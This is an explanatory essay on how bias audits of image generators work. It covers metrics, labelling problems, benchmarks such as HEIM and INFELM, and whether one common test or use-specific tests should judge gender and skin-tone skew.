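# Bias audits of image generators and the uses they are meant for

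## What a bias test of an image generator measures

An image generator, or text-to-image model, is a program that turns a written description (the prompt) into a picture. Midjourney, Stable Diffusion, OpenAI's GPT Image and Google's Nano Banana are among the best known, and people use them to make advertisements, lecture slides, game characters and news illustrations. A prompt usually leaves out details that the picture has to show, and the generator fills them in from patterns in its training images. For example, "a photo of a judge" doesn't specify the judge's sex, age or skin colour. The results can be very lopsided. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites a count by Bloomberg in which an early version of Stable Diffusion drew women in about 3% of its pictures of judges, although 34% of American judges were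 women.

A bias audit is a documented test of how a system treats or portrays groups of people, run to support a judgement about that system. Most audits of image generators have the same basic structure.

### One audit from start to finish

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, examined whether successive versions of Stable Diffusion had become less stereotyped. They first put each of 20 occupations into five wordings that mention no gender, such as "a photo of a scientist" and "a headshot of a scientist". A prompt family is a set of prompts like these, which ask for the same kind of content in the same form.

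An image generator starts each picture from random noise, and a number called the seed determines that noise. The same prompt with a new seed gives a new picture, so one picture is almost no evidence of a tendency. Gupta and Brown ran every prompt with the same 20 seeds on four versions of the model, which gave them 100 images per occupation per version and 8,000 in total.

They then ran DeepFace, a program that guesses gender from a face, on all 8,000. It labeled 76.4% as men. Even for the ten occupations they classed as historically female, the share was 57.6%.

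To interpret a share, the auditor compares it with a reference distribution, which is the mix of groups the auditor treats as the standard, such as equal shares or workforce statistics. Which standard is right is contested. The difference between the images and the standard is called the demographic skew. For example, women are 48% of American scientists but between 1% and 18% of the scientists in the images, depending on the version. With 100 images, the sampling error is at most about 9.8 percentage points either way, so chance cannot explain a gap of that size.

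The last step would be to set a pass mark, which Gupta and Brown did not do. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and finds that most audits either just report a disparity or measure the distance to some ideal, without deciding how much is too much. The paper does cite a 2023 study by Ranjita Naik and Besmira Nushi that used a band of five points around US workforce figures; 8 of 43 occupations fell inside it. To check a band that narrow, an auditor would need around 385 images per occupation just to reduce the sampling error to five points.

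### Three formulas

The simplest score is the gap between two groups' shares. For one prompt that yields *m* pictures of men and *w* pictures of women:

gap = |m − w| / (m + w)

Eight men and twelve women give 4/20, or 0.2. The score runs from 0 (an even split) to 1 (one gender only), and Lyu and colleagues average it over all prompts to get a figure for the whole model. Taking the absolute value keeps opposite biases from cancelling in that average. A generator that draws every chief executive as a man and every nurse as a woman scores 1 on those two prompts. If the auditor averaged the signed differences instead, the same generator would score 0.

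With more than two groups, or a standard other than equal shares, auditors can use total variation distance. Write *p* for each group's share of the images and *q* for its share in the reference distribution:

distance = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |pₖ − qₖ|)

Suppose the reference is 50%, 30% and 20% for three groups, and the generated images are 80%, 15% and 5%. The differences are 30, 15 and 15 percentage points, and half their sum is 30 points, or 0.30. This means 30% of the images would have to switch groups to match the reference.

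The remaining formula concerns prompts that do state a gender or skin tone. Prompt adherence is how often the image shows what the prompt asked for, and the score is the difference between two groups:

difference = (correct images of A / images requested of A) − (correct images of B / images requested of B)

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *IMPLICIT-Bench* that the open model Qwen-Image draws a man for "a mover helping with relocation". When they asked for "a woman mover", it still drew a man in every image they sampled. In the scenes where the model's default was strongest, requests that matched the stereotype succeeded 97% of the time and requests that contradicted it 54% of the time, a difference of 43 points. Dai and colleagues kept 1,831 of 4,705 candidate scenes because Qwen-Image leaned towards the stereotype in them, so the 43-point difference does not represent ordinary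 prompts.

A generator can be skewed and still adhere to prompts. It might draw only men when the prompt doesn't specify gender, but draw a woman every time a user asks for one. A designer who always specifies gender would never notice the skew.

### What goes into the score

*Context Matters* (Luna, Wu and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the published metrics for gender bias and sorts them into three families by the evidence they use.

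The largest family of bias tests measures predicted gender, and the audit by Gupta and Brown belongs to it. A classifier or a human labels each person's gender, and the auditor counts the labels. Nothing else in the image affects the score. A generator scores perfectly if half its engineers are women, even if every woman is in a tight dress and every man is at a workbench.

Metrics based on embedding similarity do not need the label. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image, with similar images getting similar lists. The auditor generates pictures for "a doctor", "a male doctor" and "a female doctor", then measures which of the two gendered sets is closer to the neutral one. The result is hard to interpret because clothes, background and posture affect the similarity as well as faces. The network that computes the embeddings also has its own biases. *Neutral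 Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) cites earlier research which found that CLIP, a network many auditors use, matches the word "person" on its own more readily to white and male faces.

The third family of tests measures performance on a later task. An auditor can run the images through a nudity filter and compare how often it flags images of women and of men, or show the images to volunteers and then test their implicit associations. These tests come closest to measuring the consequences of bias, but only for the task the auditor chose. A high flag rate for women may also be caused by the filter rather than the images.

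### Labelling a face that belongs to nobody

Counting the men and women in generated images is difficult. Lyu and colleagues labelled 6,000 generated images by hand, and in 12.48% of them the annotators could not settle on a gender because the picture showed several people, no people, or a person from behind. The researchers then ran seven automatic labellers on the same images, and none reproduced the true level of bias. The worst, a variant of CLIP, overstated one model's bias by 26.95%, which moved it from the least biased of the three models to the second most biased.

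That labeller was right 98.2% of the time when it gave an answer. It went wrong because it discarded about four in five clear images as too uncertain, and the ones it kept were an unrepresentative sample. High accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee a sound audit. Discarding images is common. For example, the pipeline of *BiasIG* (2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of prompts and metrics for use on many models), drops any image that its labeller repeatedly fails to read. This is harmless only if the dropped images have the same mix of people as the rest.

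How much labelling errors matter depends on the size of the effect. Gupta and Brown validated DeepFace on just 50 images, only one of them judged the results, and they admit that this is limited evidence. But a labeller would have to mislabel many images, always in the same direction, to turn an even split into 76% men. The same labeller would be poorly suited to deciding whether a model produces 50% or 55% men.

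Even with better software, a gender label on a generated face can only record how a viewer reads the picture, because there is no real person whose gender could make the label right or wrong. Most tools offer the viewer two gender options.

Many auditors measure skin tone on the Monk scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). Balestri notes that lighting alone can shift a face by more than one step. *Colorism in Multimodal AI* (Maurya, Shukla and Panat, 2026) tested labellers on photographs of real people. On average, 60 human volunteers missed the correct step by 1.46, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini missed it by 0.93. The paper did not measure the error on generated faces, which could be larger or smaller.

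Some traits hardly show in a picture. For disability, sexual orientation, nationality and socioeconomic status, Dai and colleagues' automatic judges detected neither the stereotype nor its opposite in more than 70% of neutral images, so a low bias score on those traits is not evidence that a model is free of the stereotype.

### The harms an auditor might look for

Researchers commonly distinguish representational harm, which comes from how pictures show a group or leave it out, from allocative harm, in which a group loses opportunities, resources or fair treatment. Luna and colleagues list five harms and use "representational" more narrowly, to mean who appears at all. In their example, police ask for a sketch of "a person" who robbed someone, and the generator draws a man by default. Their list also includes stereotyping harm, which ties a group to a role or trait, as when the generator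 draws "a nurse" as a woman and "an engineer" as a man. Dignitary harm, another of the five, comes from degrading pictures, such as a female game character wearing far less than her male counterpart.

Quality-of-service harm means that the tool works worse for one group, as when a health agency asks for a woman doctor encouraging vaccination and gets a nurse. Allocative harm would occur in the police sketch example if detectives started looking for a man because the picture shows one. The same sketch in a comic book would not mislead an investigation. An auditor can find the other four harms at least partly by looking at images, but allocative harm occurs only when somebody acts on them.

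### Two kinds of context, two kinds of system

The word "context" is confusing here because it can mean two things. Prompt context is the setting or activity that the prompt names, such as the park in "a doctor in a park". Deployment context is where the finished picture is used: the product, task, audience and institution.

*Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (Entezami, Lan and Endres, 2026) varies the prompt while keeping the deployment context fixed. Its prompts all come from university course material, and the pictures would all be used on lecture slides. GPT Image 2 drew a man all 64 times when prompted for one person programming alone, but drew 114 men and 105 women when prompted for people programming together. Small changes in wording also affect the output. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), Midjourney drew men in 82.1% of pictures when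 the prompt named an occupation and 65.7% when it described the role instead. These comparisons show how the output depends on the prompt, but they don't measure how the pictures affect students.

An audit's result can also depend on whether the auditor tests the trained model alone, called the base model, or the served system, which is the product customers use, including its prompt rewriting, filters and default settings. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, found that OpenAI's DALL-E favoured women. They noticed during the experiment that OpenAI was changing their prompts, which may explain the result. Filters can also leave an auditor with missing images. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of the neutral requests that Dai and colleagues sent it.

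Comparisons across companies often mix tests of base models with tests of deployed systems. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), an audit of 27 systems, ran open models with fixed seeds and default settings and tested proprietary ones at their deployed defaults. Outsiders can rarely test a proprietary model any other way, because the provider (the company that makes the model available) doesn't release the base model. A deployer, who builds the model into a product or uses it at work, may add further prompts and filters.

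### Are the images still skewed?

Mostly yes, though the pattern is messier than it was in 2023. Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, asked five generators for chief executives, nurses, software engineers, teachers and athletes, once with a neutral prompt and once with a fairness-aware prompt that added an instruction to be diverse. The neutral prompt for a software engineer produced no women at all in four of the five. The added instruction had wildly different effects:

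| Generator | Women among software engineers, neutral prompt | With the diversity instruction |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 60% | 100% |
| Imagen 4.0 | 0% | 90% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0% | 43% |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 0% | 30% |
| Grok-2 Image | 0% | 100% |

Each of these cells is based on ten or fewer images. A generator that draws women a quarter of the time would still produce only men in about one of every eighteen sets of ten images, so a single zero is weak evidence. Chance is a less likely explanation for four zeros out of five, or for Grok-2's change from no women to only women.

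In a much larger audit of skin tone, Maurya and colleagues prompted three commercial generators from Google, OpenAI and xAI for ID-card portraits of people in 210 occupations, describing each person as "from a high income family" or "from a low income family". They analysed 2,515 usable images. Faces in the lighter half of the Monk scale made up 96.4% of the high-income portraits and 69.4% of the low-income ones. Every occupation appeared at both income levels, so the choice of jobs cannot explain the difference. Dimmer lighting in the low-income portraits might explain some of it, but the gap remained when the prompt specified a plain background and a neutral expression.

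Some models, however, come close to gender balance overall. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, found that the best of 13 commercial models came close to parity, which suggests that strong skew is a design choice. *BAFIS* (2026) reports a nearly equal gender split for FLUX.1-dev and no more bias across the models it tested than in German labour statistics. But overall balance can hide skew within occupations. In the neutral pictures of Raza and colleagues, FLUX.1-dev averaged 57% women over the five occupations, yet it produced no women among the software engineers and no men among the nurses.

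People disagree about which test to use. Some want every generator tested with the same prompts and metrics, so that the results are comparable and providers can be held to them. Others think that a police sketch and a classroom slide cannot be judged by the same score, and that the use of the images should determine which harms to test for and how.

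## The case for one common test

Published audits of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 are hard to reconcile. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), a safety report on a later generator, men make up 86% of the people DALL-E 3 drew for prompts about one person, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person". Raza and colleagues asked it for software engineers and got 60% women. In *INFELM* (2025), Jin, Liu and colleagues ranked it the least gender-biased of nine models. These results can all be true because the audits used different prompts, labelling and scores. But a school can't use them to judge whether DALL-E 3 is better than a rival, and a regulator couldn't use them as a standard to enforce.

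People who build common benchmarks want to hold everything constant except the model. If everyone uses the same prompts, number of images, labeller and formula, a large difference in score has to come from the models.

### HEIM, an early common test

Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, complained that every paper used its own datasets and metrics. They listed 12 aspects of a generator that matter in practice, including image quality, bias, toxicity and speed, and found that earlier work had covered only 11% of the possible model-aspect pairs. They then built HEIM, a benchmark that tests 26 models on all 12 aspects, so that developers and users could make "informed decisions based on comparable assessments". Its rankings are now out of date, but its design is a good guide to how such tests work.

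The bias part uses 37 prompts about occupations, personal descriptions and mental disorders, such as "a photo of the face of a poor person". Each model generates eight images per prompt. CLIP classifies each image as closer to "a photo of a male" or "a photo of a female", and the score is the distance between the share of images classified as female and one half. For skin tone, a program finds the skin-coloured pixels, matches them to the nearest of the ten tones on the Monk scale, and compares the result with an even spread over all ten.

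Lee and colleagues report the results as win rates, meaning how often a model beats another picked at random. DALL-E 2 beat 97% of its rivals at matching the prompt and 76% on skin tone, but only 10% on gender. A small model called minDALL-E beat every rival on gender but only 15% at matching the prompt. Buyers need a common test to see that trade-off, because one who looked at gender bias alone would have chosen a generator that often draws the wrong thing.

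HEIM also has a separate "fairness" aspect. Testers replace male words with female ones in ordinary captions, or rewrite the captions in African American English, and check whether the pictures still match. For about half the models, the pictures matched less well after these changes.

Lee and colleagues admit that their bias scores cover only binary gender and skin tone. A more basic problem is that they use only eight images per prompt. A generator that chose men and women by coin toss would draw exactly four of each only about a quarter of the time, and the gap between the two shares would average about 0.27. The problem is worse for skin tone because eight images can't cover ten steps, so even the best possible set scores 0.4, when 0 is supposed to mean perfect balance.

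These flaws affect every model equally, so the ranking can still be informative when the scores mean little. Labelling errors are more serious because they can differ from model to model. Lyu and colleagues found that using a variant of CLIP changed the ranking of the three models they compared.

### INFELM, a larger test with a pass mark

Jin and colleagues, who work at TikTok, aimed to fix several of HEIM's weaknesses. They wrote 246 prompts covering six sensitive subjects, including jobs, wealth, crime and beauty. The prompts include "a thief", "a Harvard student" and "an attractive person". Nine models each generated 100 images per prompt, about 221,000 in all. With 100 images, the coin-toss generator's average gap falls from 0.27 to about 0.08.

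INFELM also introduces a new skin-tone classifier. HEIM's older method averages the colours of the skin pixels and picks the nearest Monk step, but the steps are unevenly spaced in colour space. Steps 5 and 6 cover most of that space, so most faces are assigned to them. INFELM's classifier keeps the 15 dominant skin colours and combines them with features of the face's shape, which a neural network learned from synthetic faces in dim, natural and bright light. Counting a label as right if it was within one step, the new classifier's precision on 2,337 synthetic test faces was 90%, against 36% for HEIM's method.

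That is a big improvement, but I'd be a poor buyer of it without reading the details.

The network learned about face shape from synthetic faces made by RealisticVision v5.1, one of the nine models under test. Face shape is an unreliable guide to skin tone, because people with similar features can have quite different skin tones. INFELM also groups the ten skin-tone steps into five bands of two, so a label that is one step off can count as correct and still put the face in the wrong band.

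INFELM has two kinds of score. The representation score measures demographic skew as total variation distance does, but divides the sum by *Z* instead of 2:

skew = (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |pₖ − qₖ|) / Z

*Z* is the largest value the sum can reach, so the score runs from 0 to 1. Jin and colleagues use equal shares as the reference, but the formula would also work with official statistics. For two genders, *Z* is 1 and the score is the gap between the two shares. For five skin-tone bands, *Z* is 1.6, which the sum reaches when every image falls into one band.

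The alignment score is the share of images that don't follow the prompt on gender or skin tone. Jin and colleagues added it because Google's Gemini had generated images of people of the wrong ethnicity, a failure that a test rewarding only variety would miss.

Here are six of the nine models (lower is better in every column):

| Generator | Gender skew | Skin-tone skew | Gender errors | Skin-tone errors |
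|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 0.360 | 0.594 | 0.019 | 0.486 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 0.584 | 0.507 | 0.028 | 0.709 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 0.605 | 0.521 | 0.003 | 0.675 |
| Openjourney v4 | 0.728 | 0.435 | 0.032 | 0.684 |
| SDXL Lightning | 0.772 | 0.728 | 0.002 | 0.628 |
| RealisticVision v6.0 | 0.871 | 0.806 | 0.064 | 0.748 |

No model was best at everything. DALL-E 3 scored best on gender skew but came sixth of nine on skin tone, where Openjourney v4 scored best. Skin-tone errors averaged 67% across the nine models, but the test itself may cause some of them. The sample prompts contain the phrases "a black CEO" and "an Asian firefighter", neither of which specifies a single band of the Monk skin-tone scale.

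### The four-fifths rule

Jin and colleagues borrowed the four-fifths rule from American employment law to decide how much skew is too much. Under guidelines that four federal agencies adopted in 1978, an employer calculates the share of applicants it hired from each group. A rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb for deciding when to look closer, and the employer can still defend the selection method as related to the job.

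INFELM's version of the four-fifths rule is a skew below 0.2, which is a different and looser test. A split of 59% men and 41% women scores 0.18 and passes, although 41 divided by 59 is 0.69, well short of four-fifths. The gap can be wider with five skin-tone bands. A generator that puts 5% of its people in the darkest band and 23.75% in each of the others scores 0.19 and passes, although the darkest band appears about a fifth as often as any other. The looser test didn't change the verdicts, since the lowest skew in the study was 0.360 and every model failed.

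The deeper problem is that pictures have no applicants. Suppose 100 men and 25 women apply for a job, and the employer hires 20 of the men and 5 of the women. Both rates are 20%, so the employer passes easily, even though 80% of the new staff are men. Twenty pictures of men and five of women would score 0.6 on INFELM and fail badly. The employment rule adjusts for who applied, but an auditor of pictures has to use a reference distribution instead. The result then depends heavily on the reference chosen, and the four-fifths threshold does nothing to justify that choice.

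The rule would fit prompt adherence much better, with requests for each group as the natural equivalent of applications and correct images as the equivalent of hires. Dai and colleagues found that Qwen-Image succeeded on 54% of requests that went against the stereotype and 97% of requests that matched it. The ratio is 0.56, which clearly fails the rule. INFELM doesn't use the rule this way and only requires an overall error rate below 20%, so a model that got 95% of requests for men and 70% of requests for women right would pass if the two kinds of request were equally common.

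A defender of common tests can accept all this and still want a pass mark. Smith and colleagues found that most audits set none. A pass mark that applies to everyone is somewhat arbitrary, but it is at least harder to change after the results come in.

### One base model, many products

A fault in a widely used model turns up in many places. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people make 4 billion images a week through ChatGPT, the company's coding tool Codex, and the interface other firms use to build its models into their products. Anyone can fine-tune an open model, training it further on a smaller set of pictures, and share the result. Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, counted about 56,000 text-to-image models on the sharing site Hugging Face. It would be wasteful for every user of every fine-tuned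 version to rediscover a fault inherited from the original model.

This argument is right that a bad result for a base model is a useful warning to everyone downstream, but a good result doesn't clear the products built on it. All three fine-tuned models in INFELM were about as skewed on gender as the Stable Diffusion versions or more so, which suggests that fine-tuning rarely repairs the problem. It can also make skew worse. Stable Diffusion v1.5 had a skin-tone skew of 0.507, while the two RealisticVision models, which hobbyists tuned for photographic realism, scored above 0.8. The difference was even starker in HEIM, where Stable Diffusion v1.5 beat 64% of its rivals on skin tone and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, a fine-tuned version of it, beat none. Products built on a base model therefore need the test too, and a ready-made test is easy to repeat.

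Vice and colleagues ran the same bias test on 103 open models released between August 2022 and December 2024. General-purpose models became less biased over the period, while models for art and anime became more biased. Nobody could have made this comparison from separate audits that used different prompts.

"Biased" has an unusual meaning here, though. The survey did not measure gender or skin tone at all. Each model drew 100 everyday objects three times, and software compared the objects in the pictures with those in the prompts. The method comes from Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, who call it "objective, domain-agnostic". It combines three measurements:

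score = −[ln(D) + ln(1 − H) + ln(1 − M)]

*D* is high when the unrequested objects are varied and low when a few keep recurring. *H* is the mismatch between the objects requested and the objects drawn, so a tree behind an apple raises it. *M* is how often a classifier cannot find the requested object. Stable Diffusion v1.4 has a *D* of 11.73, an *H* of 0.562 and an *M* of 0, which give an overall score of −1.64. Lower scores are better. Version 3.5 Large reached −1.77, but the popular SDXL base model, released between the two, scored −1.45, so progress was not steady.

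A score like this rates a model trained to draw Pokémon as biased for drawing Pokémon, though Vice and colleagues accept that such results may be deliberate. A better score for objects also doesn't imply fairer pictures of people. The four versions of Stable Diffusion in Gupta and Brown's study still drew men 76% of the time. The survey shows what a common test can do at scale, but it provides little evidence about how these models treat social groups.

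### When developers choose the test

OpenAI's 2025 addendum shows how much an audit's results can depend on its prompts. The company's new GPT-4o generator drew 79% men for prompts about one person, but 56% for prompts about groups, such as "three construction workers". OpenAI published both figures, but a less candid company could have published only the second and claimed near parity.

The addendum has other useful figures:

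| Measure, prompts about one person | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o generator |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| Prompts that gave more than one gender in 20 tries | 35% | 46% |
| White people | 90% | 67% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Very dark skin | 0% | 0% |

The second row is more informative than the first. The same gender appeared in all 20 tries for 54% of the prompts. If every prompt had a 21% chance of producing a woman, fewer than 1% would have given only men. Most of the skew therefore comes from particular prompts, and the overall average hides this.

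OpenAI also tested for the opposite mistake, using prompts such as "the founding fathers", where we know from history what the people looked like. The new generator matched expectations 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL-E 3. The company set no pass mark for the other tests and denied that any single balance is "correct", but it promised to use variety within prompts as a key metric for future progress on gender.

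OpenAI's later reports dropped the subject of demographic bias. Its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 covers pictures that break the company's content rules. Hostile prompts produced 685 such pictures out of 3,112, and the filters caught 658 of them. In the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), the share of hostile prompts that got an unsafe picture past the filters falls from 1.64% to 1.09% for one of two new models and 1.41% for the other. The categories include hate, violence and sexual content. Neither card includes a count of the men, women or skin tones in pictures from ordinary prompts, so a generator that drew every engineer as a man could get a perfect score on all of these tests.

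So a buyer can't learn from these two cards whether the 79% has gone up or down. Outsiders have had to check for themselves, as Entezami and colleagues did with GPT Image 2. A company that designs its own test can stop running it, or at least stop publishing the results, which is probably the best practical argument for a common test that somebody other than the developer maintains.

A fixed test also protects testers from suspicion when they have an interest in the results. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, made SDXL Lightning, which ranked second worst of the nine models on INFELM's combined skew. Staff of Adobe and Aleph Alpha helped to write HEIM, which tested a model from each company. Lee and colleagues released HEIM's code, generated images and human ratings, so sceptics can check whether those models got special treatment.

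Publishing the prompts, however, lets a developer train a model to produce balanced pictures for those prompts without changing its output for any others. Keeping some prompts secret and replacing them regularly would help, but outsiders could then check less of the test.

Small deployers gain the most from a ready-made test. Jin and colleagues needed about 11,000 hand-labelled faces just to build and check their skin-tone classifier. A five-person firm that makes school worksheets will not do that, and may not know that it should. If it designed its own audit, it might easily test only ten convenient prompts. But it could read a published table or run a free tool like the one behind the 103-model survey, which needs only 300 images.

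### One score or several

Much of the criticism of common tests is really criticism of reducing their results to a single number. INFELM averages skew and errors into one score, and DALL-E 3 has the best, 0.365. That score doesn't show that DALL-E 3 was in the bottom half on skin tone. The average also gives SDXL Lightning and RealisticVision v5.1 the same 0.533, although the first is more skewed on gender and the second on skin tone. Weighting the components equally is a choice that nothing in the data supports.

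A common set of tests is easier to defend. Every model gets the same tests, and the results stay in separate columns, as they do in HEIM. Models can still be compared and developers still can't pick their own prompts, but nobody has to agree on how many points of gender skew equal one point of skin-tone error. Using the same table, a clinic that needs pictures of skin conditions can start with the skin-tone columns, while a publisher of careers guides may care more about gender.

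## The case that the right test depends on the use

Supporters of use-specific audits think it isn't enough for a clinic and a publisher to read different columns of the same table of audit results. Whoever built the table also chose the prompts, the standard of comparison and perhaps a pass mark, which may suit the publisher but not the clinic.

### The argument in steps

The argument is short:

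1. Every bias test fixes a set of prompts, a reference distribution, a metric and a pass mark.
2. Different uses of a generator call for different choices of these.
3. So a generator that passes the test for one use has not thereby passed the test for another.

The first step is true almost by definition. INFELM, for example, specifies all four. HEIM has no cut-off, but anyone who rejects a model because of its HEIM score has set one.

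The prompts are the easiest of the four choices to overlook. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow their account of AI testing from the social sciences, where researchers have long tried to measure vague and disputed concepts such as democracy or ideology. A tester has to specify a population (here, all the prompts the score is supposed to cover) and a way of sampling from it. Those two decisions determine what the score means and whether it applies to prompts outside the test. Wallach and colleagues conclude that a test shown to be valid in one context may not be valid in another, so testers have to check again each time they use it in a new context.

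Teachers and game designers plainly type different prompts, but the argument depends mostly on its second step, that the pass mark should vary too. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025), Raman, Shen and colleagues think that knowing how people use a system should inform both the tests and the tolerance for failure. Their examples are summarising patients' records and answering students' questions.

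No two uses are identical, and if every difference counted, an audit of a product could not be relied on even a month later. Supporters of use-specific tests need to say which differences matter. A sensible answer is that a difference matters when it would change one of the four choices. A brochure about plumbing and a brochure about nursing need different prompts, but they could share a reference, a metric and a pass mark. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) includes a chart that matches fairness metrics to contexts, but acknowledges that it may be "too prescriptive in certain cases".

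The conclusion leaves open whether the generator would pass the second test. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026), a paper on how people interpret the results of generative AI, argues that a local pass may be genuine, and that the problem is giving it a wider meaning without adding evidence. A supporter of common tests could accept all three steps of the argument and still expect that scores usually carry over from one use to another. Only experiments can settle whether they do.

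### Where the argument comes from

The idea is older than good image generators. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) wrote about software that helps make decisions about people, such as which job applicants to interview or which defendants to release before trial. Programmers learn to value portable code, which works the same way wherever someone installs it. Selbst and colleagues argue that this habit misleads programmers about fairness, because fairness is a property of the people, rules and software together. They call the mistake the portability trap.

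One of their illustrations is a development project for which French engineers designed light bulbs and generators. The equipment failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villagers might share a generator, or how people metered and paid for electricity.

They argue that the use must determine the metric because errors have different consequences in different uses. When software screens résumés, a wrongful rejection can end an applicant's chances, while a wrongful acceptance gives the employer a little extra work. When software rates defendants, wrongly rating someone as dangerous can keep that person in jail. An auditor could check whether either kind of error falls equally on different groups, but no theorem determines which kind to check.

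Selbst and colleagues also describe a risk score that comes with a guarantee about racial disparity. The guarantee depends on judges following the score, and they often don't. Similarly, a generator might draw women in half its pictures of engineers, but if a magazine's picture editor mostly chooses pictures of men, readers will see mostly men.

This is good evidence that fairness tests for decision software don't transfer well from one use to another. It is weaker evidence about image generators, where there is usually no applicant or defendant and the harm from an error is harder to trace. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) reports that people in industry had trouble adapting ready-made fairness toolkits to their own uses, but that may just be because the toolkits were badly designed.

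*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to general-purpose systems. LLMs are large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and the paper includes text-to-image systems among them. Developers can adjust a tool that predicts reoffending to the population of one court district. A general-purpose model has no single population to adjust to, because people everywhere use it for many purposes. The paper cites a 2021 mathematical result by Lechner and colleagues that no nontrivial model can be fair across all the populations it might be used on.

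They also point out that a fact can be a source of bias in one task and necessary in another. A lender should probably ignore an applicant's gender, but a doctor may need to know whether a patient is pregnant. A model stripped of everything related to gender would be useless to the doctor. Raman and colleagues give a sharper example. Old American property deeds sometimes contain clauses that bar people of certain races from owning or living in the house, and researchers use language models to find these clauses. A model "de-biased" so that it never produced racist language might no longer be able to do this.

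The title of *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* makes a stronger claim than an auditor needs. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop the argument mathematically and that someone may invent a definition of fairness that avoids the problem. A common measurement may also still be useful, just as crash tests help car buyers even though no car is safe on every road. But image generators do share the problem of having no specified population to represent. Anthis and colleagues ask what mix of men and women a search for "CEO" should return, and leave open whether it should be equal shares or the actual mix of chief executives where the searcher lives. A generator that serves the whole world can't match every country's mix with one set of pictures.

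Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar case about safety in a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. They use the example of a phishing email that asks its reader to click a link before some urgent deadline. The email is ordinary, and the harm is in the linked web page, which the model that wrote the email has no access to. To stop the model from writing phishing emails, its developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that, with a few exceptions, safety questions make no sense without a specified context.

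Narayanan and Kapoor's essay doesn't settle the question for bias, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. They wrote mainly about misuse and think their argument applies "less strongly" to problems such as bias. They also accept that some content, such as sexual images of children, is bad however it is used. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, objects to blanket statements in either direction, because some fixes belong in the model and others in the product or the setting where people use it.

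Cullen's objection seems right for pictures. A generator that draws one group in a degrading way whatever the prompt is a bad choice for almost any job. Qwen-Image's failure to draw a woman mover on request is a similar fault, because it affects every user who wants one. A common test can reasonably look for faults like these. The case for matching the test to the use is much stronger for skew in images from prompts that leave gender open, because the same numbers can count for or against a generator depending on the use.

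### Two generators and three jobs

In an invented example, two generators, A and B, each draw many pictures of engineers for an auditor in a country where 16% of engineers are women.

| Prompt and result | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| "An engineer": share of women | 15% | 40% |
| "A woman engineer": images that comply | 90% | 80% |
| "A man engineer": images that comply | 99% | 98% |

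The parity gap between men and women is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 for A and 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 for B.

The auditor measures distance from the workforce using total variation distance. With only two groups, this is the absolute difference between the share of women in the images and their share in the workforce, so A scores |0.15 − 0.16| = 0.01 and B scores |0.40 − 0.16| = 0.24.

The adherence gap between requests for men and for women is 0.99 − 0.90 = 0.09 for A and 0.98 − 0.80 = 0.18 for B.

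| Score (lower is better) | Generator A | Generator B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity gap | 0.70 | 0.20 | B |
| Distance from workforce | 0.01 | 0.24 | A |
| Adherence gap | 0.09 | 0.18 | A |

The ranking reverses, although nothing about the generators has changed. Which of them is less biased depends on what someone wants the pictures for.

A school wants a brochure to show teenagers who could become an engineer, and its designer types "an engineer" twelve times. Equal shares of men and women are a defensible standard here because the brochure is about the future, not the present workforce. Generator B would draw about five women on average and generator A about two. A also has about a one in seven chance of drawing no women at all, compared with about one in 460 for B, so the school should choose B.

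A statistics office wants to illustrate a labour-market report's chapter on who works in engineering now. Readers may take the pictures as part of the information, and a chapter with 40% women in its pictures and 16% in its tables would confuse them. A's pictures match the tables almost perfectly. But in a country where 40% of engineers are women, A's distance would be 0.25 and B's would be zero.

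An architecture firm builds the generator into software that makes users choose a gender for every figure they place in a drawing. Users therefore never request "an engineer" without a gender, which is the case the first two scores measure. The relevant measure is how often the tool gets the gender wrong, and for whom. Someone who wants a woman engineer needs 1.25 attempts on average with B and 1.11 with A. Someone who wants a man needs hardly more than one attempt with either. A is better for both kinds of request and treats them more equally.

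The right test depends on how people write the prompts and who checks the pictures, as well as what the pictures are for. If the school's designer explicitly asked for six women and six men, the careers brochure would have the same purpose, but the adherence gap would matter and A would be the better choice.

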